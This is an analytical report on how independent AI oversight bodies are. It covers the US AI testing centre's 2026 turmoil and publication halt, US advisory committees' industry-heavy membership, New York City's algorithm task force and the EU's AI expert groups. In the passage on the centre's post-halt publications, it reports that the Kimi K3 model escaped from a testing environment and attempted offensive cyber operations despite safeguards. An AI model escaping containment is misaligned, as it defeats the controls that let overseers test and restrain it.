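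A third of the centre's money this year came as a loan from a fund that the executive branch runs, which is a poor way to fund a testing body. Unless Congress raises the appropriation, the centre's budget will drop back to $10 million when the loan runs out. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki page, puts the first budget, in March 2024, at $10 million. If that is correct, the regular funding has not grown since then. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff, which would leave the American centre with a few dozen at most.

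Transformer is the main source for the centre's finances and the bills about its future. It discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that funds much work on AI risk. Its article argues for a stronger centre. The article's account of the main events of 2026 matches news agency and newspaper reports, but its judgement that the centre has been "sidelined" deserves a little more caution.

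### The events of 2026

Some accounts of what happened to the centre in 2026 come from the public record, and others come from anonymous sources.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | The White House forces out the director, Collin Burns, after four days | Removal widely reported; motive from unnamed officials |
| 5 May | The centre announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Public announcement |
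| Later in May | The announcement disappears from the government's website | Removal reported as fact; White House instruction from unnamed sources |
| 2 June | Trump signs an executive order on AI security | Public text |
| June | Officials tell the centre to stop publishing model assessments | Unnamed sources; later reports confirm the effect |
| 20 July | The next director, Chris Fall, confirms his resignation | On record, without a reason |
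| 13 August | A congressman writes to the Commerce Department about the halt | Public letter |
| By 8 November | Staff report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

Burns came to the centre from Anthropic. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, officials attributed his removal partly to the administration's quarrel with the company, which the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted in February after it refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The decision is hard to defend as a precaution against developers' influence. A director fresh from a company he assesses has an obvious conflict of interest, but Burns's employment history was already known when the government hired him. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, and he was still in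 post that summer.

The May announcement was also awkwardly timed, coming a day after The New York Times reported that the administration was considering a review of new models, which intelligence and cyber officials might oversee (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). The new agreements, together with existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, let the centre test models from five leading developers. The Commerce Department then took the announcement down without explanation. White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished the executive order, according to unnamed people cited in a June Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The removal hid little, because Microsoft had published its own announcement, *Advancing AI evaluation*. But the companies' websites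 are now a better source than the government's for finding out whose models it tests.

Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). It set up a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. The National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury are to draw up a secret benchmark for deciding which models count as frontier models, and the NSA will apply it (heise online, *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*). The centre had been doing much the same work in a civilian office that could publish. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group a job the centre already had.

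About a week after the signing, the Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told the centre to stop issuing its assessments while they put the order into effect. Nobody announced an end date, and five months later the Associated Press said the centre was still not publishing its research. The centre went on testing models internally.

Fall left on 20 July, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Straight Arrow News counted him as the third testing chief lost in about a year. The director of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director since then. An acting head with a larger job elsewhere is not well placed to fight for the right to publish, and the government can replace one without attracting the press coverage that followed Burns's removal.

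The Associated Press reported that Congress began asking about the halt in August. One letter came from Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, who wanted the centre to keep studying how AI models manipulate their outputs and objected that its results "are no longer being published" (Khanna, 2026). As a member of the minority party, he could embarrass the department but could not compel it to answer.

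In the November story, the two former officials said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They requested anonymity to protect colleagues still working there. The Associated Press did not say which office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Little has become public since. In late November NIST's page still presented the centre as part of NIST and did not mention any informal reporting to the White House. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord, to set dates for its auditors and internal controls. A Reuters report, published by CNA as *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), lists no role for the centre.

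### What the centre published after the halt

The halt was only partial. On 17 July the centre released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese developer's model. Later that month it published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which it and the British institute assessed a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. In the autumn NIST issued the centre's guidance on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing. NIST's lists for this period include no assessment of an American model.

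Officials could defend this pattern. The new order concerned models that American developers had not yet released, and a report on what such a model can do might help an attacker or give away a trade secret. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so a report on it reveals little that a competent user couldn't find out. However, the government did publish its finding that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, whose developer is Chinese, allow the model to help develop cyber exploits. A security official might want to keep that kind of detail quiet.

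Suppressing the Kimi K3 study would also have achieved little, because the British institute could have published it alone. Khanna quotes the study's finding that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive cyber operations, and adds that the model escaped from a testing environment in August.

The quality of the GLM-5.2 assessment counts in the staff's favour. They called the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and judged it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was only about six months older. They found that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American reference models, but thought it potentially more resistant to jailbreaks and agent hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. Staff who wrote whatever their sponsor wanted would probably have left out the praise. The centre's 2025 evaluation of the Chinese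 company DeepSeek differed mainly in its presentation. It found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security, and in NIST's press release Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates".

### Pressure from the sponsor and pressure from developers

Every intervention on record in 2026 came from the government, the centre's sponsor. White House officials removed a director, had an announcement deleted and stopped publication, and no source reports that a developer asked for any of this. OpenAI instead published a policy blueprint in early June that called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said to reporters that the centre could carry out sophisticated tests. Unnamed sources told the Journal that OpenAI also talked to administration officials about preserving the centre's power.

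OpenAI's support does not show that the centre was independent of the developers, because a company has commercial reasons to prefer a tester that it knows well and that cannot hold up a release. The alternative in June was a group of security agencies, and analysts told the Journal that developers might worry about those agencies calling a model risky and slowing its launch. In May, before the halt, Hatheway had argued that the centre was not independent of industry. The centre worked through voluntary agreements and described itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

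The centre's output before June gives her argument some support. NIST lists joint tests with Britain of two American models in late 2024, under the centre's first name. After that, the centre singled out only Chinese developers' models for public evaluation. Criticism of American models reached the public in 2025 through the companies themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote in blog posts that British and American government researchers had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in their systems, CyberScoop reported. By mid-2026 the companies were no longer publishing such findings from the American centre. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre.

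The centre was publishing almost no criticism of the companies it had agreements with even before it was told to stop. The halt was still a real loss, because it removed the chance of such criticism. Possible explanations for the earlier silence include reluctance to upset companies that could withdraw access, a mission that directed attention to China, and too few staff. The available evidence is not enough to tell which of them applies. The British institute, which has much more money but relies similarly on voluntary access, did publish adverse findings on American models in 2026. This is evidence against the idea that voluntary access alone explains the centre's silence.

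Industry might also have influenced the centre through its government sponsor. The critics in the Associated Press story feared this, with some reason. The administration's first AI czar, David Sacks, and its senior AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, both came from technology investment. Both left their posts in 2026, but Sacks still advises the White House, and he warned that overzealous testing by any organisation could slow the deployment of models.

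But Sacks does not seem to have been behind the halt. The Journal described the June order as a victory for Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security. That month the government also restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A government captured by the industry would probably not have done that to its two leading companies. Most likely, security officials wanted control over testing and regarded publication as a risk. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national-security matter calls for secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Whether or not anybody intended to help developers, they benefit from that secrecy because it keeps faults in their models out of public view.

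### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a body to coordinate the government's AI policy, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members. The vice chair is Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is also a member.

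Trump created the Force, and everyone named to it so far holds office in his administration, so it answers to him. It is a convened panel only in the loosest sense, because its members advise the government they serve in. If it continues to include only federal officials, it will be exempt from the requirements that advisory committees open their meetings and balance their membership.

Kupor gave some idea of its plans in a television interview on 12 October. He wanted the government to be able to check companies' safety claims itself, without waiting for them to report that they had done the work. He suggested that outside auditors might report to corporate boards, while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. That would be stronger than self-reporting, but MeriTalk's account of the interview mentions no role for the public and does not specify whether the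 officials doing the checking would come from the testing centre. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights organisation, raised the same difficulty with the Associated Press, asking what role government testing plays if companies are setting up their own evaluation teams and hiring outside evaluators.

### The argument for moving closer to the White House

The centre's distance from the president had left it with little influence, and the events of June 2026 lend some support to the hope that closer ties to the White House would bring it prominence and money. Fall received a briefing on the capabilities of Anthropic's new models, and his office seems to have tested them days before Anthropic had to take them offline. Transformer's account of how the government reached the decision to take them offline is mostly about other people who had influence with Trump, including Bessent, Sacks and his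 chief of staff, Susie Wiles. They treated the centre's evaluations as a minor input. If the centre's staff had been in regular contact with the White House, someone there might have read the test results before acting.

Britain offers a partial precedent, since the chief technology officer of its institute was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. But she held both roles openly, and her institute went on publishing. An informal reporting line leaves no public record of what the White House asks for, and staff who receive a suggestion that way have no formal decision to appeal. The White House's recent record on disclosure is also poor. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the National Cyber Director's office declined in early November to hand over key documents about the voluntary testing framework. In September,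 the administration had agreed to a deal over the documents with Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

If the optimists are right, the benefits should show up as a permanent director, a bigger budget request or a new assessment of an American model. None of these had appeared by early December, but a few weeks is a short time to judge by.

### Remedies before Congress

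One of three changes lawmakers have discussed is to write the centre into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in the last week of June, would do this and leave the centre's work largely unchanged. A future Commerce Secretary could then no longer abolish the centre by announcement, or replace its mission that way as Lutnick did in 2025. The added stability might also help the centre recruit people whom AI companies would pay far more.

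Legal status alone would have prevented few of the events of 2026. The White House could still have dismissed Burns and told the centre to keep its assessments private, because a statutory office can still take orders from the president's staff. Transformer's summary of the bill includes neither a fixed term for the director nor a duty to publish, both of which state audit offices regard as basic to independence. Writing the centre's current mission into law would also carry a risk, because the office that tests American companies would then have a statutory duty to defend them against foreign regulation.

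The second remedy is more funding. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million for the centre, ten times its regular appropriation. Supporters tried to put something closer to that sum into the AI Security and Innovation Act, but their amendments were blocked by a rule that a bill may not give an agency more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. The act now uses that ceiling. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, thought this would let the centre do what it does now "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

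A larger budget would mainly reduce the centre's dependence on developers. The centre could hire more people who might otherwise work for the companies, and it could buy computing power, which according to Hatheway is mostly in private hands. It would still have no right to see any model, since access would depend on agreements. A larger budget would not protect the centre from its sponsor either, because an authorisation only permits spending and Congress would still decide the actual sum each year. An administration that disliked a report could ask Congress for less the next time.

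The third remedy, moving the centre out of NIST, has several versions. The AI Security and Innovation Act asks only for a study of whether the centre should become another Commerce office or a standalone agency within the department. The Great American AI Act would keep it in Commerce but give it something close to a regulator's role, licensing and overseeing the private organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, though they could ignore its recommendations. That would at least give the centre legal power over the auditors. But the draft also contained a preemption clause, which would make federal law override state law, and most Democrats found it too broad. At the time of Transformer's article, the clause had left the bill almost no chance of passing in that Congress, and its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

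Some lawmakers have also discussed moving the centre to the Departments of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety testing. That objection is fair, but the alternatives have conflicts of their own. The Energy Department has national-security laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so the centre's parent would still have business ties to developers. The War Department blacklisted Anthropic in February, and the centre's reports would probably become harder to publish there. In any of these departments, the centre would remain under the president, whose officials issued the instructions in 2026.

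## US federal advisory committees and New York City's algorithm task force

The staff of the testing centre are government employees, and the president's officials can give them orders. Outside experts who advise the US government have more formal protection, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs how agencies use them. More than 1,000 groups work under the Act, according to The Fulcrum's *Federal AI Advisory Committee Disbanded Under Trump’s Executive Order*, and most of their members are volunteers with careers elsewhere. The government therefore has little hold over their income, but it can still choose the members, decide what information they see and dismiss them.

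### What the 1972 Act requires

An agency must balance a committee's membership and open its meetings to the public, and it must file a charter stating the committee's purpose before the committee can meet. It must also keep minutes and announce each meeting in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, normally at least 15 days ahead. It can close a meeting for reasons such as classified material or trade secrets, and the many committees that judge grant applications work in private.

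These rules let the public see what a committee does, but they don't entitle the committee to see an agency's files or oblige anyone to take its advice. If a committee that advises the president publishes a report, the president must tell Congress within a year what he proposes to do or why he will do nothing.

No official has the power to punish violations of the Act, so outsiders enforce it by suing. A Nature analysis of April 2026, reprinted in Scientific American as *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, describes two recent cases. In the first, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the government's vaccine committee and chosen replacements. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the replacements, ruling that the new membership probably broke the Act's requirement of balance. In the second, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked five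 critics of mainstream climate science to write a report, without announcing the group or opening its meetings. Two campaign groups sued and won in January 2026, but the report had already been public for months. Their lawsuit also brought out emails in which the department's own reviewers called the findings "misleading".

A president can end a committee that he or an agency created, or let its two-year term expire. Renewal can be a formality. The White House's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) lists committees ranging from the Religious Liberty Commission to the advisory committees of several national monuments. A president cannot lawfully abolish a committee that a statute requires, but his officials can decline to convene it. In 2025, the leaders of the National Institutes of Health cut thousands of projects without convening the board that Congress had mandated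 to review the agency's management.

When the arrangement works, committees can give unwelcome advice. Juan Meza, a mathematician at the University of California, Merced, told NPR that a committee he sat on once advised the Energy Department's leaders against investing in supercomputers, and that the leaders reluctantly agreed. He said "the fact that we were supposed to be independent" gave members some leeway to refuse (Michigan Public, *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, 2026). Kelly Holley-Bockelmann, who chaired NASA's astrophysics committee, said the agency sometimes ignored the committee's advice, but members thought it important to put it on record.

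### Who sat on three AI bodies

The National AI Advisory Committee has the firmest legal footing of the federal bodies that advise on AI. Congress created it by statute during the first Trump administration (FedScoop), and the Commerce Department named its members in 2022 (NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*). The Homeland Security Department set up its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024, on President Biden's orders, to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and airports. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) covers all of science. Each president creates his own version, and Trump named his first 13 members in March 2026 (White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026)).

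The table groups each body's original members by their main employer or business when they were appointed. Microsoft and Google build models and sell cloud computing, but appear only as developers.

| Members from | National committee, 2022 | Homeland Security board, 2024 | PCAST, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI developers | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Chip makers | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud companies | 1 | 1 | 2 |
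| Other businesses and investors | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Universities | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Civil society, including a union | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Public office | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 22 | 13 |

Developers, chip makers and cloud companies held 22% of the seats on the national committee, 41% on the Homeland Security board and 46% on PCAST. The share held by businesses of any kind rose from about half on the national committee to 12 of 13 seats on PCAST. Some classifications are debatable, such as counting Adobe and IBM as developers when neither competes at the frontier. Reclassifying them would lower the Homeland Security figure to 32%.

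Company members were also more senior on the Homeland Security board. They included the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whereas companies on the national committee mostly sent heads of policy, research or responsible AI. A chief executive can commit the company to something on the spot, which is useful to a government that wants cooperation, but having one in the room also makes frank criticism harder.

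When Trump founded his PCAST in January 2025, the White House promised leading scientists and technologists "from industry, academia, and government" (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025)). The 13 people he named 14 months later included one university researcher and at least nine billionaires, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*. R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* reports that every member has a financial interest in AI, and that seven lead or once led companies whose revenues depend directly on its growth. One of these companies, Nvidia, took in $216 billion in its last financial year, nearly 90% from data centres and AI.

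The council may have up to 24 members, so later appointments could improve the balance. Two of the 13 members run nuclear energy companies. A council that exists to promote new technology may also reasonably want people who have built some. The membership became a more serious problem when the government asked the same people to assess the risks of AI.

### What the national committee and the Homeland Security board published

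The national committee had no laboratory and no access to unreleased models, and Congress did not ask it to judge companies. Its duties, as NIST lists them, include advice on competitiveness, the workforce, research funding, accountability and legal rights. NIST archived the committee's work in January 2025 (NIST, *NAIAC*, 2025). The titles include findings on AI safety, a recommendation on privacy in government data, and one from September 2024 on field tests of AI tools for the police. The committee's former page, *National AI Advisory Committee*, also lists a recommendation for public summaries of how high-risk AI is used. Recommendations like these are mostly demands on government agencies that use AI, and are more likely to embarrass those agencies than developers.

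On 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump returned to office, the committee voted for a draft report setting out ten priorities for the new administration. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025), lists American competitiveness and innovation first among their themes. The members closed by saying they looked forward to offering "ongoing guidance".

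The draft reads as if the committee hoped to survive a change of sponsor, though competitiveness had been among its legal duties from the start. The draft was also more than flattery, since it proposed a federal framework for evaluating and testing AI models. MeriTalk's *Fed AI Committee Offers Recommendations for Trump* describes the framework as building on FedRAMP, the programme that checks the security of cloud services before agencies buy them. Developers would have had to deal with such a framework, and the committee that proposed it included members from six companies that build models, make chips or rent out computing power.

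The committee adopted its reports by vote. To find out which members resisted a passage, readers have to consult the meeting records, which the 1972 Act requires. It is less clear what happened to the committee after the January vote. Trump could not lawfully abolish it because Congress had created it, but the first members' three-year terms were due to end in the spring of 2025. An administration that does not want a committee's advice can leave the seats empty, as British ministers did with their data-ethics board.

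The Homeland Security board was easier to keep private because Biden's order placed it under a section of the Homeland Security Act that lets the secretary exempt a committee from the 1972 Act. In November 2024 the department published the main product of its work with the board, a voluntary framework that divides responsibility for safe AI in critical infrastructure among cloud providers, developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and governments. Developers, for example, were to test their models for dangerous capabilities. The framework did not name any company as having fallen short, and no board member, including the five from civil society, is known to have published a dissent.

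The members had agreed on a text that OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Microsoft could all sign, so its mildness is unsurprising. It does contain a promise by chief executives that outsiders can later hold them to. The board itself lasted less than a year, too short a time to do so. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* lists it among the bodies that the department ended in response to an executive order of 19 February 2025, which told officials to find unnecessary advisory committees.

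### PCAST and the report on AI risk

On 15 October 2026 the administration's Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting and agreed to commission PCAST to write a report on AI risk. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The Force has until mid-February 2027, 120 days, to finish its own work, so a later PCAST report would be of little use to it. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

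The third area, "model control", would have some PCAST members assess their own companies. It concerns whether companies such as Google and Meta can keep their systems within bounds, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg are both members. Huang's Nvidia and Lisa Su's AMD sell chips to the developers and would lose sales if the report led to slower development. Nobody on the council represents a civil-liberties or consumer group. The Force has promised to consult such people itself, but they would have no vote on what PCAST writes.

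OpenAI and Anthropic have no seat on Trump's tech advisory council. Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, noted the absence of Altman and Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models. Criticism of Meta or Google by name would be much stronger evidence that the council can judge its own members' businesses than criticism of OpenAI or Anthropic, which compete with Zuckerberg's and Brin's companies.

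The other worry is the council's sponsor, the White House. Its co-chairs are David Sacks, a White House adviser who is wary of overzealous testing, and Michael Kratsios, who works in the White House. The White House told the Associated Press in November that Trump had commissioned the risk report, and linked it to keeping America's lead in AI. Even before PCAST had members, Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, complained that the administration's list of its scientific achievements for 2025 did not mention the council, and asked for more transparency about it.

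The 1972 Act should help, because it requires PCAST to give public notice of its meetings. The Department of Energy's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)*, a notice for a July 2024 meeting, cites the Act as the reason for the announcement. Under Biden, the council also livestreamed its meetings. Members can still do much of the drafting in private, because working groups that report to the full council don't usually have to meet in public. The first public test was to be a meeting on 6 November 2026 to advise the Force, but the administration postponed it that day, after a sharp fall in technology shares, and gave no reason. The Energy Department's website then listed the meeting for 13 November, according to CNA's *Trump administration delays meeting of high-profile tech panel*.

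### The terminations of 2025

The February 2025 order that ended the Homeland Security board reached far beyond AI. Nature found that the administration had terminated more than 100 advisory committees to science agencies that year. The journal compared official records for 2025 with those for earlier years, which are public back to 1997, looking at how many meetings were open to the public and how that number compared with the number of closed meetings.

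| Agency | Committees ended in 2025 | Change in meetings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health and Human Services | 77, more than a quarter of its total | 91 open meetings, against a ten-year average of 255 |
| National Science Foundation | 14 of 52 | No figure given |
| Energy | 6, replaced by one | No figure given |
| NASA | 6 of 11 | 10 meetings, against a ten-year average of 35 |

The health department had ended two committees in the previous fiscal year, and only once since 1997 had it ended more than ten in a year. The ratio of its open meetings to closed ones fell from over 9% to 4%, partly because committees that review grants, which always meet in private, mostly survived the closures. The fall is still a loss to the public, since the committees that ended were the ones people could watch.

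A count like this does not show which committees were useful and which were barely functioning. Carrie Wolinetz, who ran several panels at the National Institutes of Health and criticises the cuts, accepted that some had become "vestiges". The energy department says it consolidated its committees, and NASA calls its changes a restructuring. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that had sued over the climate panel, later counted 150 terminations at science agencies in 2025, according to Michigan Public. The White House described the committees as "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective" but did not explain individual decisions.

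Cuts on this scale are poor evidence that any one committee had offended its sponsor. On 25 February 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying and property, ended a 20-member committee on the responsible use of AI in government. The committee had been working on AI only since about October and had not yet published anything on the subject that could have caused offence. The agency also closed its committee on open government that day, as Daniel Schuman, a member, announced (Schuman (2025), in *Trump terminates open government federal advisory committee*), so both closures look like part of the general cuts.

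One former member of the AI committee, speaking anonymously to The Fulcrum, suspected a more specific motive, that the administration wanted to rewrite the rules for federal purchasing and the committee's recommendations would have been in the way. Nothing else supports this claim, though a sponsor can end a committee to avoid future advice as well as to punish past advice. The Fulcrum also calls the committee statutory, which would have made its abolition unlawful, but traces it only to the 1972 Act, which sets rules for committees and does not create them. The agency had therefore more likely founded the committee itself and was free to close it.

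After the Commerce Department ended the Census Bureau's scientific advisory committee in March 2025, its members re-formed as an independent group and published their own recommendations. They were still free to criticise but no longer had an official channel for advising the bureau.

### New York City's task force

Members of New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force were willing to criticise the city in public, but the city gave them very little information. The task force examined software that city agencies used to make or support decisions about people, in fields such as policing, child welfare and school admissions. It did not examine frontier models or the companies that build them, and it finished in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. It is relevant here as an example of how a government briefs a panel it has convened.

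In 2017 City Council member James Vacca proposed a law requiring agencies to publish the source code of software they used to make decisions and to let members of the public test it with their own data. After objections about security and companies' trade secrets, the council passed a much weaker version, Local Law 49 of 2018, which set up a task force instead. The task force was to recommend how the city should decide which systems needed oversight, how people could get an explanation of a decision, how to check systems for bias and what to make public. But the law did not oblige the city to disclose proprietary information, or anything that would interfere with policing or public safety, so the task force began with no power to see the systems it was to write rules for.

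Mayor Bill de Blasio named the task force's members in May 2018, and city officials led the group. The outsiders included Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist; Solon Barocas of Cornell University, who studies fairness in machine learning; and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a research centre on the social effects of AI. Several members asked the city for a list of the systems its agencies used, or at least some detailed examples.

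Task force members were still asking for information about the systems the city used in April 2019, when the City Council held a hearing on their progress. Stoyanovich and Barocas testified that the city had not provided it and that members could not write credible recommendations without it. Officials cited privacy and security. The two members agreed that some details might need protection but said this did not justify withholding everything. About 11 of the 18 months the law allowed had passed by then, and the task force held its first public forum only at the end of that month. Members later heard about a few examples, but the city never gave them a full inventory.

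The officials' position has some merit. The law called for procedures, and a group can design a right to an explanation without auditing each program the right would cover. The legal definition of an automated decision system was also so broad that members argued over whether it included ordinary spreadsheets, so a complete list would have been hard to compile. But some problems with a procedure only show up in particular cases. If a contract with a software company forbids an agency to reveal how a score is calculated, the agency cannot explain the score to the person it affects, and members who have not seen the contract won't know that their recommendation is unworkable.

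The final report, published in November 2019, recommended a central structure in the city government to guide agencies, more public education about the technology, and further work on which systems the rules should cover. It did not assess any individual system. The same day, de Blasio signed an executive order creating an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer within his administration.

In December the AI Now Institute published a shadow report, *Confronting Black Boxes*, edited by its policy research director, Rashida Richardson. The report criticised the city for keeping information from the task force and involving the public too little, and it gave other governments recommendations drawn from researchers and campaigners. AI Now was not a neutral observer, since Whittaker had been a member of the task force and the institute had long campaigned for disclosure. But Stoyanovich and Barocas,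 who were not on its staff, had made the same central complaint to the council in April.

The members could speak this freely because they had other jobs and the city did not control their careers. Their criticism was limited to the process. They could tell the public that the city was withholding information, but they had not seen enough of its software to say whether it was biased. They depended mostly on their sponsor, the city, which ran the systems, held the records and appointed them. The software companies affected the task force's work through their trade secrets, which the law protected. The list that members had asked for required legislation, and Local Law 35 of 2022 requires city agencies to report every year on the algorithmic tools they use.

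## The European Union's two expert groups on AI

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has convened two panels of outside AI experts under different rules. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which worked from 2018 to 2020, wrote ethical guidelines and included many people from industry. The scientific panel that the Commission appointed in June 2026 helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and nobody who works for an AI company may sit on it. Developers therefore have much less influence over the second panel, but it depends more on the Commission, which runs its secretariat, decides which company documents it may see and publishes its opinions.

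### Industry's share of the first group

The Commission chose the 52 members in June 2018 from applicants to an open call. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group. Some members served as individuals and others represented organisations. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, represented the European University Association.

Between 20 and 24 of the 52 members came from companies, trade associations or investment firms, depending on whether one counts the chairman, two investors and a consultant. Industry was therefore the largest bloc, at 38% to 46%, but not a majority. A few of these members, such as those from Google and IBM, worked for companies that build AI models. Most came from businesses such as Airbus, Bosch, Bayer and Zalando, which mainly use AI in their products and services and would have had to comply with any strict rules.

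Some of the academics also had industry ties. EUobserver reported that Luciano Floridi, an Oxford professor who became a pivotal Commission adviser on AI ethics, had extensive funding ties to large technology companies, as did many other experts who advised the EU. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the Commission refused a request for the members' declarations of independence because they contained personal data. Outsiders therefore could not find out whether any member had declared such a tie, or whether the Commission had checked.

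### How the red lines disappeared

Metzinger's task was to draft the "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Candidates included lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an op-ed for the German newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, Metzinger wrote that the chairman first asked whether the group could drop the word "non-negotiable". He wrote that industry members, and others who wanted a positive vision, then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" altogether. The April 2019 guidelines discussed autonomous weapons and citizen scoring only as "critical concerns".

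Ursula Pachl, who sat on the group for the European consumer organisation BEUC, gives a similar account in *No red lines*, by the Berlin watchdog AlgorithmWatch. She says that industry members wanted to play down the risks, and that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl in particular made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl headed Digitaleurope, a lobby association whose members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, so the largest developers were represented even where they had no employee in the group. A section in which Metzinger and others warned about the long-term risks of highly intelligent systems was also removed.

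Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to AlgorithmWatch, so this history comes mostly from people who lost the argument. But Pachl and Metzinger represented different interests and agree on the main point. The group was writing a joint position that nearly everybody had to accept, so a determined bloc with fewer than half the seats could remove a phrase that most members would have kept. Metzinger counted only four ethicists among the 52 members, which left few people with a professional reason to defend the wording.

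### Dissent by members

At a European Parliament event on 19 March 2019, three weeks before the guidelines were published, Metzinger (2019) showed slides in which he called them "strongly industry-dominated" and said their concrete recommendations lacked real substance. In his op-ed, he called the Commission's process ethical white-washing. He also thought the phrase "trustworthy AI" was nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy. Yet in the extracts that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished as *Expert commentary*, he calls the document a compromise he is "not proud" of, but still the best in the world on the subject.

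In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was not a member of the group but had worked with Metzinger on passages that it did not use. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation with a seat on the group, also stayed in while criticising it. Its analyst Daniel Leufer later said that Access Now had called out the industry's dominance and pushed for regulation and red lines. Access Now takes money from technology companies too, and Leufer said that it was "not an anti-tech lobby either", but it had at least criticised the companies as a group.

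The Commission did not remove Metzinger. He was still a member in April 2020, when he and Mark Coeckelbergh, a University of Vienna philosopher who also sat on the group, attacked the Commission's White Paper on AI. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, they complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The German version, *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, appeared under the question of whether the ethicists had been only a fig leaf.

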